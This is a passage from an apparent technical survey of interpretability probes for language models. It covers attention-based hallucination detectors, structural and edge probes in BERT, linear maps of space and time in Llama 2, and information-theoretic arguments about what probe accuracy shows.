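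They compared this probe with probes on hidden states in two settings. In the first, the stretches of text are the spans that GPT-4o marked, so each is either entirely supported or entirely hallucinated. In the second, the stretches are eight-token windows, and a window counts as hallucinated if any part of it is. The second setting is more realistic, because nobody knows the boundaries of a hallucination while the model is still writing. The scores are AUROCs, the chance that the probe ranks a random supported stretch above a random hallucinated one, where 0.5 is guessing. The hidden states come from layer 28 of 32.

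| Training task | Stretches | Probe input | Same task | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Marked spans | Hidden states | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| Questions | Marked spans | Lookback ratios | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Summaries | Marked spans | Hidden states | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Summaries | Marked spans | Lookback ratios | 0.888 | 0.820 |
| Questions | Windows | Hidden states | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Questions | Windows | Lookback ratios | 0.871 | 0.661 |
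| Summaries | Windows | Hidden states | 0.952 | 0.588 |
| Summaries | Windows | Lookback ratios | 0.853 | 0.660 |

With windows, the hidden-state probe is much better on the task it was trained for and worse on the other. It scored 0.973 on held-out answers, so memorising individual training examples can't fully explain why it did worse on the other task. It seems to have learned signs of hallucination specific to question answering. The lookback ratios contain less information, so they may have given their probe fewer task-specific signs to use.

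With marked spans, however, the probes differ by at most 0.027 on the other task, and which one does better depends on the training task. The evidence that attention maps generalise better therefore comes mostly from the window results. Even with windows, an AUROC of 0.66 means that the probe gets about one comparison in three wrong, which is weak support for a global claim about how the model hallucinates.

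The probe's weights also complicate the original hypothesis. For heads with positive weights, more attention to the prompt predicts a supported answer, but for heads with negative weights, more attention to the generated text does. When Chuang and colleagues trained on questions and tested on summaries with marked spans, the 100 most positive heads reached 0.754, the 100 most negative 0.744, and the 100 with the largest weights of either sign 0.828. Ten heads reached only 0.712. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the positive heads keep the answer grounded in the document and the negative heads keep it self-consistent.

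The probe was also used to guide text generation. The model repeatedly proposed eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the probe selected the one it scored as best supported. On a new set of news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent, while hidden-state probes brought no improvement. The signal is therefore useful, at least within summarisation. But this procedure filters the model's proposals without changing its attention, so it does not show that low attention to the document causes hallucinations.

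### A second test of the lookback ratio

Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, retrained the lookback probe using its original code but their own prompts. They also proposed simpler features. The simplest, Sum, is the total attention a head assigns to the passage, excluding the instructions and the question. Unlike the lookback ratio, this total tends to shrink as the answer grows and attention spreads over more tokens, so they gave the probe the passage's share of the text as an extra input.

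They also described each token using the attention map from the step after the model selected it, when the token is part of the input. The model computes its attention before it selects a token, so the map from the selection step is the same whichever token it selects.

The table shows AUROCs on Llama 2 using windows, with each probe tested on the task it was not trained for. XSum and CNN/Daily Mail are summarisation datasets, and the other two contain questions.

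| Probe input | Questions to XSum | Questions to CNN/Daily Mail | Summaries to HotpotQA | Summaries to Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.603 | 0.623 | 0.704 | 0.611 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| Sum, selected heads | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |
| Sum, all heads | 0.582 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.660 |

The lookback probe scored only 0.521, barely better than guessing, when trained on summaries and tested on Natural Questions. Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.660. The hidden-state probe now did better than the lookback probe on this transfer. The apparent advantage of lookback ratios evidently depends on details of the set-up, which may include the prompt, since the ratio counts attention to the whole prompt and not just to the document.

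Matys and colleagues present Sum as the more stable feature, and it has the best score in every column. But they tried several ways of selecting heads and reported the one with the best results across the test sets, so the scores in the third row are biased upward. Without selection, Sum does worse than both other probes on XSum.

Their results on other models are also mixed, and neither hidden states nor attention features are reliably better across models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden-state probe trained on summaries reached 0.860 on HotpotQA, while the best attention feature reached 0.766. For Gemma 2 9B, a probe on the last layer's hidden states scored 0.316 in the same test, which is well below 0.5 and means its ranking was closer to the reverse of the correct one.

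### The shape of the attention map

A ratio reduces each row of the attention map to one number. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, tried to keep more of the map by treating it as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as link strengths. Graph theorists often study the eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian, a matrix that can reveal bottlenecks. Binkowski and colleagues hypothesised that hallucinations involve disturbed information flow between tokens.

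Their Laplacian is $L = D - A$. The matrix $D$ has entries only on its diagonal, and the entry for token $i$ is the average attention that it receives from itself and all later tokens. No token attends to later ones, so $A$ and $L$ have only zeros above the diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are just its diagonal entries:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{ui} - A_{ii}$$

A spectral feature is therefore the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives to itself. For example, in a text of three tokens, the second might assign weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to the first two tokens, and the third might assign 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to all three. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight there is 1. It receives $(1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.7$ on average, which gives $\lambda_1 = 0.7 - 1 = -0.3$. The other two values are $(0.4 + 0.3)/2 - 0.4 = -0.05$ and $0.2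 - 0.2 = 0$.

The probe receives up to 100 of the largest values from each head, compressed to 512 numbers. Sorting the values discards information about which tokens they came from. Under the formula, the first token's value cannot be above zero, so an attention sink there cannot produce one of the large positive values.

In these experiments, a hallucination was a wrong answer to a question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.889 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.843 for a probe that used only each token's attention to itself. Combining all layers worked better than using the best single layer. When Binkowski and colleagues tested the TriviaQA probe on other datasets, it scored 0.818 on Natural Questions and 0.702 on questions from conversations, but 0.522 on TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often answer wrongly. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.829. TruthfulQA is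 small and unbalanced, which may partly explain the gap.

The comparison included only attention-based features, so the results do not show whether hidden states would do better. They also do not test the hypothesis about bottlenecks, because a classifier can succeed with Laplacian eigenvalues for any reason that makes attention differ between right and wrong answers, such as the kind of question being asked.

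Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated attention maps as images. They trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of maps from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, then grouped each head's maps by visual similarity. A classifier given only the group of each head's map could predict whether a completion of Java code was correct. Its accuracy was 55 to 70 per cent, depending on the task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

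Katzy and colleagues present attention patterns as a scalable signal for "global interpretability". The method scales, since they grouped more than 400 million maps, but they acknowledge that it identifies patterns rather than explaining them. Accuracy was 55 to 60 per cent for tasks such as completing a variable name, so most of what determines correctness remains unexplained.

### Probes on head outputs

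Luo and Specia describe truthfulness classifiers from Li and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which are trained on head outputs instead of attention maps. Each head has its own probe, so the probes' accuracies show which heads best separate true statements from false ones. This is a global finding about the heads, but a head with an accurate probe may be one of many places where the model carries the same information.

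Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, looked for attention heads with particular roles in reasoning. They split 570 questions into 3,402 subquestions and labelled each with one of eight functions, including retrieving information from the text, recalling knowledge and calculating. GPT-4o proposed the subquestions and labels, and human annotators checked them. As a model answered each subquestion, the researchers recorded every head's output at the five most important tokens of the answer. They then trained a small neural network to predict the function from all the heads together, and ranked heads by how strongly they influenced its prediction.

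Ma and colleagues describe the resulting "cognitive heads" as sparse, though how sparse they are depends on the cutoff. For Llama 3.1 8B, their rule selects 59 heads for calculation and 139 for inference, about 6 and 14 per cent of the total.

The ranking has two other weaknesses. Subquestions about calculation usually contain numbers, so a head that only responds to digits would help the classifier without doing any arithmetic. The classifier also receives each head's output together with the average output of its layer, which includes information from the layer's other heads.

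Ma and colleagues therefore suppressed the selected heads and measured how often the model's answer stayed similar to its original one. For retrieval questions, the share fell to 8.2 per cent, compared with 84.7 per cent when they suppressed the same number of random heads. So the selected heads clearly matter for those questions. It is less clear that they are specific to retrieval:

| Suppressed heads in Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval answers preserved (%) | Recall answers preserved (%) |
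|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 |

Suppressing the retrieval heads disrupted knowledge recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads did, according to a yes-or-no measure of similarity. Suppressing the recall heads was more disruptive according to a graded measure, and according to both measures for Qwen3 8B. These results give the labels some support, but "retrieval head" may be too narrow a name for a component that the model needs for several kinds of question. The probe could not have shown this because it had to assign each subquestion to a single function.

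### Redundancy among heads

Attributing a property to a particular head suggests that other heads lack it. Clark and colleagues noticed, however, that heads in the same layer of BERT often attend in similar ways. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) later measured how well one head's internal vectors can be reconstructed from those of others.

The study recorded the query, key and value vectors of every head on about 30,000 tokens of web text, then fitted linear regressions that predict one head's vectors from those of other heads in the same or earlier layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, five well-chosen heads accounted for an average of 76 per cent of the variance in another head's keys ($R^2$ = 0.76). A single head predicted another with an average $R^2$ below 0.05 before training and typically about 0.5 after it. The redundancy therefore comes from training,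 not from the architecture.

If one head's key vectors can be predicted linearly from those of other heads, a linear probe on that head can be replaced by one on the others. Let $k$ be the key vector of one head and $r$ the combined key vectors of five others, and suppose that $k \approx Cr$ for some matrix $C$. A probe that computes $w \cdot k$ can then be replaced by one that computes $(C^\top w) \cdot r$, which doesn't use the original head. If the approximation is good, the second probe will be nearly as accurate, so it would be arbitrary to say that the property is encoded in the first head.

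The replacement may still fail even with an $R^2$ of 0.76, because that figure is an average over all directions in the key vector and a probe uses only one. The property could lie in the 24 per cent of the variance that the other heads do not predict.

Redundancy also makes the weights of a combined probe hard to interpret. Suppose two heads always have the same lookback ratio. A probe that gives them weights of 2 and 0 makes the same predictions as one with weights of 1 and 1, or of 5 and −3. In the last case, the second head's attention to the document would seem to predict hallucination, although its ratio is identical to the first head's. Real heads are not identical, but Matys and colleagues found strong correlations between the attention features of different heads, and for some tasks 10 to 20 per cent of the heads worked about as well as all of them. The signs of the weights in the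 lookback probe may therefore tell us less about individual heads than they seem to.

The case is weaker for head outputs, which are built from values. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* reports that the heads' key projections come to overlap during training, while their value projections stay largely separate. Replacing half of the keys in Llama 3.1 8B with reconstructions lowered average accuracy on mathematical tasks by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for half of the values. The researchers did not test head outputs themselves, so Li and colleagues' truthfulness heads may still carry information that other heads lack. Retraining the probe on the other heads alone would test this more directly than measuring the accuracy of the best head.

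## Classifiers trained on hidden states

All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same hidden state, so a probe on that state can test whether the sum contains a property without identifying which head carries it. The best-known results of this kind concern BERT (2018) and Llama 2 (2023). Newer models have since replaced both, so I note below what later work has kept or changed.

### Parse trees as distances

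A parse tree links all the words of a sentence, so a classifier that labels one word at a time isn't suited to predicting it. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) instead describes the tree by the distance between each pair of words, which is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the same work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". Here "chef" is one link from "was", while "store", the word right before "was", is four links away.

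The structural probe learns a single matrix $B$ for all sentences, such that

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i, j)$$

Training minimises the absolute difference between the two sides, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence.

Take the sentence "She read books", in which "read" is the parent of both other words. The tree distances are 1 from "She" to "read", 1 from "read" to "books" and 2 from "She" to "books". Suppose the hidden states are $(1, 0, 3)$ for "She", $(0, 0, 1)$ for "read" and $(0, 1, 3)$ for "books", where the third coordinate marks nouns and pronouns. The squared distances between these raw states are 5, 5 and 2, so "She" and "books" wrongly appear to be neighbours. Now let

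$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix drops the third coordinate and leaves the points $(1, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, which match the distances in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. If a verb has three children, each child is one link from the verb and two from each of the other children. With ordinary distances, the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of children, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, the children can lie along three perpendicular axes from the verb.

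To turn the predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected each sentence's words using the links with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of the true tree's links the predicted tree contained, ignoring direction. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree from $\|Bh_i\|^2$, and they took the word with the smallest predicted depth as the root. The test sentences came from the Wall Street Journal.

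| Input to the probe | Links recovered (%) | Root identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (link neighbouring words in a chain) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
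| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

ELMo is a recurrent language model that came shortly before BERT. The most informative comparison is between probe scores on its trained first layer and on an untrained layer of the same size, which differ by 17 points. The probe alone can't explain that gap, though later control experiments tested how far such scores depend on word meaning.

BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 coordinates, so a full matrix $B$ has about a million entries. But the scores stopped improving once $B$ had 64 to 128 rows, so the tree information this probe can recover occupies a small part of the hidden-state space.

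The structural probe tests a narrow hypothesis, and Hewitt and Manning expected that a deep network trained on the same states would parse better. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) found that even a parser as lightweight as the probe recovered more links, so 82.5 per cent is not a ceiling on the syntax in BERT's states. The structural probe's contribution is a specific claim about geometry, which holds for the whole layer because one matrix has to serve every sentence.

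Researchers still use the method in 2026. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies it to BERT and four other models, including ModernBERT and GPT-J. It probes BERT-base at 26 points, whereas Hewitt and Manning probed it once per layer. It also cites a 2025 finding that the share of links recovered depends on how far apart the words are; a single average hides this variation. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a 64-row matrix at every layer and compares the predicted distance between particular words across different constructions. Researchers now use the probe to study linguistic questions beyond whether a model encodes trees.

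### Edge probing and layer profiles

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a single probe design meant to work for many linguistic tasks. The probe takes one or two spans of text and predicts a label. In "Mary pushed John", the spans might be "pushed" and "Mary", and the label would identify Mary as the one who did the pushing.

The probe shrinks each hidden state in a span, then combines the states into one vector using learned weights, which makes it an attention-pooled probe confined to the span. A small neural network then predicts the label from the span vectors. Since the probe receives only the states of words inside the spans, any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those states.

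A word on its own often gives away the answer, however. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on the model's initial word vectors, which contain no context. The F1 scores for BERT-large were:

| Task | Word vectors | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Type of entity (person, organisation and so on) | 91.8 | 96.5 |
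| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Relation between two things, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

The score of 96.5 for entities is only 4.7 points higher than the 91.8 that the word vectors reach without context. Even a large gain from context may need little understanding. On the last task, ELMo improved on its word vectors by 22 points, but telling the baseline which words were in the sentence captured more than 70 per cent of that gain. The word "caused", for example, is a strong hint that the relation is cause and effect. Across all tasks, giving ELMo's baseline one word of context on each side closed 72 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the full model.

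These scores don't show where in the network the information is. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, measured this in two ways. First, they let the probe read a weighted mixture of all layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The weights $s_\ell$ are positive, add up to 1 and are learned separately for each task, while $\gamma$ sets the overall scale. The task's "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell s_\ell$.

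Second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each layer improved the score. Suppose the F1 is 70 with word vectors alone, 85 after adding layer 1, 88 after layer 2 and 90 after layer 3, with no improvement after that. The gains are 15, 3 and 2, so the "expected layer" is $(15 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3)/20 = 1.35$.

Both measures gave broadly the same order for BERT-large: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference. Older language software followed a similar sequence, tagging words, then parsing the sentence, then working out its meaning. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order at similar relative depths.

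A layer profile is a typical global explanation because it describes the network's layers across thousands of examples. Individual sentences can depart from it. For example, the profile places entity labelling before semantic roles. But in a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probes at early layers labelled "toronto" as a place, and switched to an organisation (the sports team) only after the semantic role probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

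The order may also be a poor summary. The two measures give different depths for many tasks, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 but the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough to resolve many easy cases in the early layers. Some semantic tasks also had nearly uniform weights. Perfectly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 would give a centre of gravity of 12, which could be mistaken for a location in the middle of the network even though the information is spread throughout it.

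The choice of examples alone can also make one task appear to come before another. Suppose that, for two tasks, BERT resolves examples with nearby clues at layer 2 and examples with distant clues at layer 12. If 90 per cent of the first dataset and half of the second have nearby clues, the expected layers are 3 and 7. The profile would put the first task well before the second, even though BERT resolves examples with equally distant clues at the same layer in both tasks. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examines hidden factors of this kind.

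The order also did not appear in ELMo, where the first of the two recurrent layers was the most informative for every task. Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and left open how far the trends extend beyond BERT. I would treat the order as a fair description of averages in BERT on these datasets, not as a general rule for how language models process text.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

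A probe can also predict a quantity. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether they could draw a map of the world from a language model's hidden states. Other researchers had already read the state of the board from a model trained on Othello, but a language model would have to learn geography from ordinary text.

They gave Llama 2 the names of places, historical figures and creative works, as well as news headlines, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. They then fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights to predict the latitude and longitude of the places and a date for everything else. The table shows $R^2$ on held-out examples, using states from 60 per cent of the way through the network.

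| Data | Examples | $R^2$, 7B model | $R^2$, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| New York Times headlines (date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

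Probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons did little better than linear probes, and sometimes worse. In the 70B model, the score for world places rose only from 0.911 to 0.926. Scores increased through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

A probe could still produce a good map mostly from what it learned from its training labels. For example, a model might encode only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for every country. A regression could learn France's latitude and longitude from the labels and predict them whenever the "France" direction is active, and do the same for every other country. It would put all French towns at the same point, but its $R^2$ for the world would still be high.

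Gurnee and Tegmark tested probes on whole countries, states, boroughs, centuries, decades or years that had been left out of training. They measured the error for each item as the share of other items whose predictions were closer to the correct answer than the item's own prediction, so guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out a country raised the error for its places from 0.071 to 0.164, while leaving out a century raised the error for its historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119.

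The evidence is stronger for time than for space. If the model had only a separate marker for each century, a probe trained without eighteenth-century examples could not place that century between the seventeenth and the nineteenth. For countries, the probe tended to get the relative direction right but not the absolute position. For New York boroughs, its result was 0.433, close to guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark call the spatial result weak evidence and note that the model could still be using a hierarchy of overlapping regions.

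*More than Correlation* (2023) soon recovered latitude and longitude from two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses the data on places and creative works, but looks for smooth functions of date or location that a weighted sum of the hidden state can predict. This can reveal a curve where a regression on the date itself finds only a direction. The study still uses Llama 2 7B, so it doesn't show whether newer models have the same map.

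### Building a probe from roles and fillers

All the probes so far get their weights by fitting labelled examples. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tried to calculate a probe's weights from a hypothesis about how the hidden state is built.

The hypothesis is that a model stores a sentence as a set of roles, such as subject and object, each bound to a filler, such as "actor" or "chef". Simply adding the vectors for "actor" and "chef" would lose the difference between "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". A tensor product representation keeps it by multiplying each filler vector $f$ by its role vector $r$ to make a table, then adding up the tables:

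$$E = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

For example, let "actor" be $(1, 0)$ and "chef" $(0, 1)$, and let the subject role be $(1, 0)$ and the object role $(0, 1)$. Ignoring the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either table by $(1, 0)$ gives its first column, which represents the subject. The subject is $(1, 0)$, the vector for "actor", in the first sentence and $(0, 1)$, the vector for "chef", in the second.

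Zhang and McCoy assume that the hidden state is approximately $h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b$, where $\mathrm{vec}(E)$ is the table written out as one long vector. They fit the fillers, the roles, $W$ and $b$ to reconstruct the model's hidden states. Undoing $W$ and $b$, picking out a role's column and comparing the result with each filler then gives a probe for that role without further training. The probe is linear because all three steps are linear.

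The tests used 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They also used small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. The table compares the percentage accuracy of constructed probes with that of ordinary trained probes.

| Model | What the probe identifies | Trained | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
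| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Object | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Recurrent network (GRU), reversing | First symbol | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| Recurrent network (GRU), reversing | Sixth symbol | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The constructed probes also largely matched trained ones on three recent language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The match in the recurrent network is perhaps more informative than the high scores, because the constructed probe performs poorly at the same position where the trained one does.

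Predicting a probe's weights supports a stronger claim than fitting them because a prediction can fail in many more ways. In the toy example with four nouns, a fitted line could reproduce 14 of the 16 possible labellings, so its success meant little. A line chosen before seeing the labels reproduces only one. Any successful probe shows that suitable weights exist, but a successful predicted probe also supports the hypothesis that produced its weights.

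Zhang and McCoy's weights fall between these two cases. They calculated the probe without training it to classify, but they had already fitted the fillers and roles to hidden states from the same kind of sentence, knowing which word was the subject. The constraints add support, because the same vector for "chef" has to work in both the subject probe and the object probe, whereas two trained probes can learn unrelated weights. In an exploratory experiment, the reconstruction also generalised to pairs of fillers and roles left out of the fitting. The clearest test would be to identify "chef" as a subject using a probe built only from sentences where "chef" was the object, because an ordinary subject probe would have no examples to learn this from.

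The claim also covers only one sentence pattern. Even for these simple sentences, the reconstructions accounted for only 64 to 74 per cent of the variance in the three language models' states.

### From lines to curves in arithmetic

A hypothesis about structure can also be about the shape that hidden states form. For example, the last digit of a count returns to 0 after 9, so a model might place the ten digits evenly around a circle, with 9 next to 0. Neither the accuracy of a linear classifier nor the $R^2$ of a linear regression would reveal this circle. The classifier can identify every digit perfectly, since a straight line can separate each point on the circle from the rest. The regression, which predicts the digit as a number from 0 to 9, would reach an $R^2$ of only 0.63.

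Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined such shapes in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They gave the models addition and multiplication problems with numbers up to 99 and kept the ones each model answered correctly. In five layers of each model, they searched the hidden state at the equals sign for 108 quantities, such as digits, carries and partial products, for a total of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity.

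They first averaged the hidden states for each value of a quantity, then found the directions in which these averages differed by more than chance. By this standard, 89 per cent of the combinations were decodable. The standard is weaker than high accuracy on held-out problems, which they did not require. The directions for different quantities also overlapped heavily, with 78 to 91 per cent of pairs more closely aligned than expected by chance.

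Kumar and colleagues then compared shapes within those directions, including a line, a circle and a helix, using a Bayesian score that penalises unnecessary flexibility. Earlier work had reported that these models place numbers on a helix. In all 338 of the most strongly supported comparisons, the best-scoring shape was either a torus, formed by combining two circles, or a "ribbon", a helix that gets wider or narrower as the value changes. A ribbon makes sense for a number such as 47, which has both a size and a last digit that recurs every ten numbers.

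A shape found for one quantity may belong to another, even when the evidence for the shape is strong. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, for example, the final 1 comes from $3 \times 7 = 21$, so a probe for the answer's last digit could succeed by reading the 21. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They called a shape "owned" if the removal strengthened the evidence for it relative to a smooth curve without repetition, and "inherited" otherwise. Only 253 of 1,330 shapes (19 per cent) were owned.

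This figure partly reflects how the test works. The last digit of a product is determined by the product of the two factors' last digits, so removing that smaller product also removes the differences between the averages for the last digit. Kumar and colleagues expected the last digit to count as inherited, and it did in all 30 cases. The 1,330 cases are also not independent, because the same quantity recurs across layers and under three ways of preparing the data. Still, the result is a serious warning for layer profiles, because a layer where a probe can read the carry may contain only the digits that determine it. Only 46 cases passed every test, including the test for an effect on the model's output.

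### What a hidden-state probe can establish

On its own, a probe shows that a property can be decoded at a particular point in the network, for the data sampled. Gurnee and Tegmark's map comes from the hidden state at the last token of a place's name, 60 per cent of the way through Llama 2 70B. They sampled places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. For these places, a weighted sum of that hidden state accounts for 91 per cent of the variance in location.

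The finding includes these details because the scores depend on them. Putting ten random tokens before each name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the names in capitals lowered them to a lesser extent. Probes that separate true statements from false ones need the same qualifications. The claim about the map is global within its range, but it does not establish whether Llama 2 uses the map when asked which of two cities is further north.

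## Theory and control experiments on what probe accuracy means

The name "Marseille" already determines the city's latitude and longitude, and a hidden state that Llama 2 computes from the name can't contain any information about the location that the name lacks. The accuracy of Gurnee and Tegmark's map therefore can't come from information that Llama 2 added, but the model may have made the location easier to extract. Researchers have disagreed about how to measure ease of extraction, and about how much of a probe's score reflects the model rather than the probe or the data.

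### Why a hidden state cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make this argument for grammatical properties of words. Let $S$ be a sentence and $T$ a property of one of its words, such as its part of speech. No computation on $S$ can increase its mutual information with $T$, a result known as the data-processing inequality:

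$$I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

The two sides are equal unless two sentences produce identical hidden states, which is extremely unlikely. If every sentence has its own hidden states, some function could recover the sentence from them, so BERT has lost no information about it.

The same reasoning applies to any network that represents different sentences differently, including an untrained one. Measured by mutual information, the raw text and a random network's hidden states contain as much information about grammar as BERT's hidden states do. Every layer of nearly every network would then contain grammatical number, so saying that layer 6 contains it is a poor global explanation of layer 6.

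Pimentel and colleagues also reject the common advice to use simple probes. Researchers give this advice because they worry that a powerful probe will learn the task by itself. But a probe $q$ can't be less surprised by the correct labels, on average, than the true uncertainty allows. Writing its average surprise as $H_q(T|R)$, where $R$ is the hidden state, we get

$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T|R)$$

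A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound on mutual information, so researchers estimating it should use the best probe available. On this view, a probe that has learned the task is no different from one that has found the property in the representation.

They tested this on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 deep probes for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's hidden state, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the initial uncertainty. For grammatical relations, the largest advantage in any language was 12 per cent.

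In six languages, however, BERT's states gave slightly worse estimates for parts of speech than fastText did. In theory, BERT's states can't contain less information than fastText's vectors, because a state that identifies the whole sentence also identifies the word. The probes had limited training data and failed to extract all of the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammar easier to extract. They urge other researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly, but don't attempt a definition themselves.

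### Information for a limited decoder

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text has, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For a reader who can't decrypt it, the message is useless. They therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

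$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T|h)$$

The last term is the lowest average surprise about the property $T$ that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve given the hidden state $h$, and the term before it is the lowest achievable without $h$. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible function, the difference is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the difference is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of $T$. Gurnee and Tegmark's $R^2$ of 0.911 is therefore a measure of the information that a linear decoder can use.

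Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the property is whether they differ. The layer holds the full bit of information about the property, but a linear probe can do no better than guess, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer adds a coordinate $c = ab$, then $a + b - 2c$ is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match, so a linear probe can extract the whole bit. Alain and Bengio's linear probes could improve with depth for the same reason.

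This answers the information argument against probing, but it makes every result depend on the choice of decoder. The right choice depends on the question. To learn what the rest of the network could extract, a researcher needs a family of decoders that resembles the rest of the network, and it isn't obvious that linear functions do.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single examples. Suppose that a predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 without the hidden state and 0.9 with it. The state then supplies $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. If the probability falls to 0.25 instead, the figure is −1 bit, because the state made the prediction worse. The dataset's usable information is the average of these figures. Nine examples at 0.85 bits and one at −1 average 0.66 bits, so the global figure can be well above zero even when the state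 makes the probe's predictions worse on some inputs.

### Random labels and selectivity

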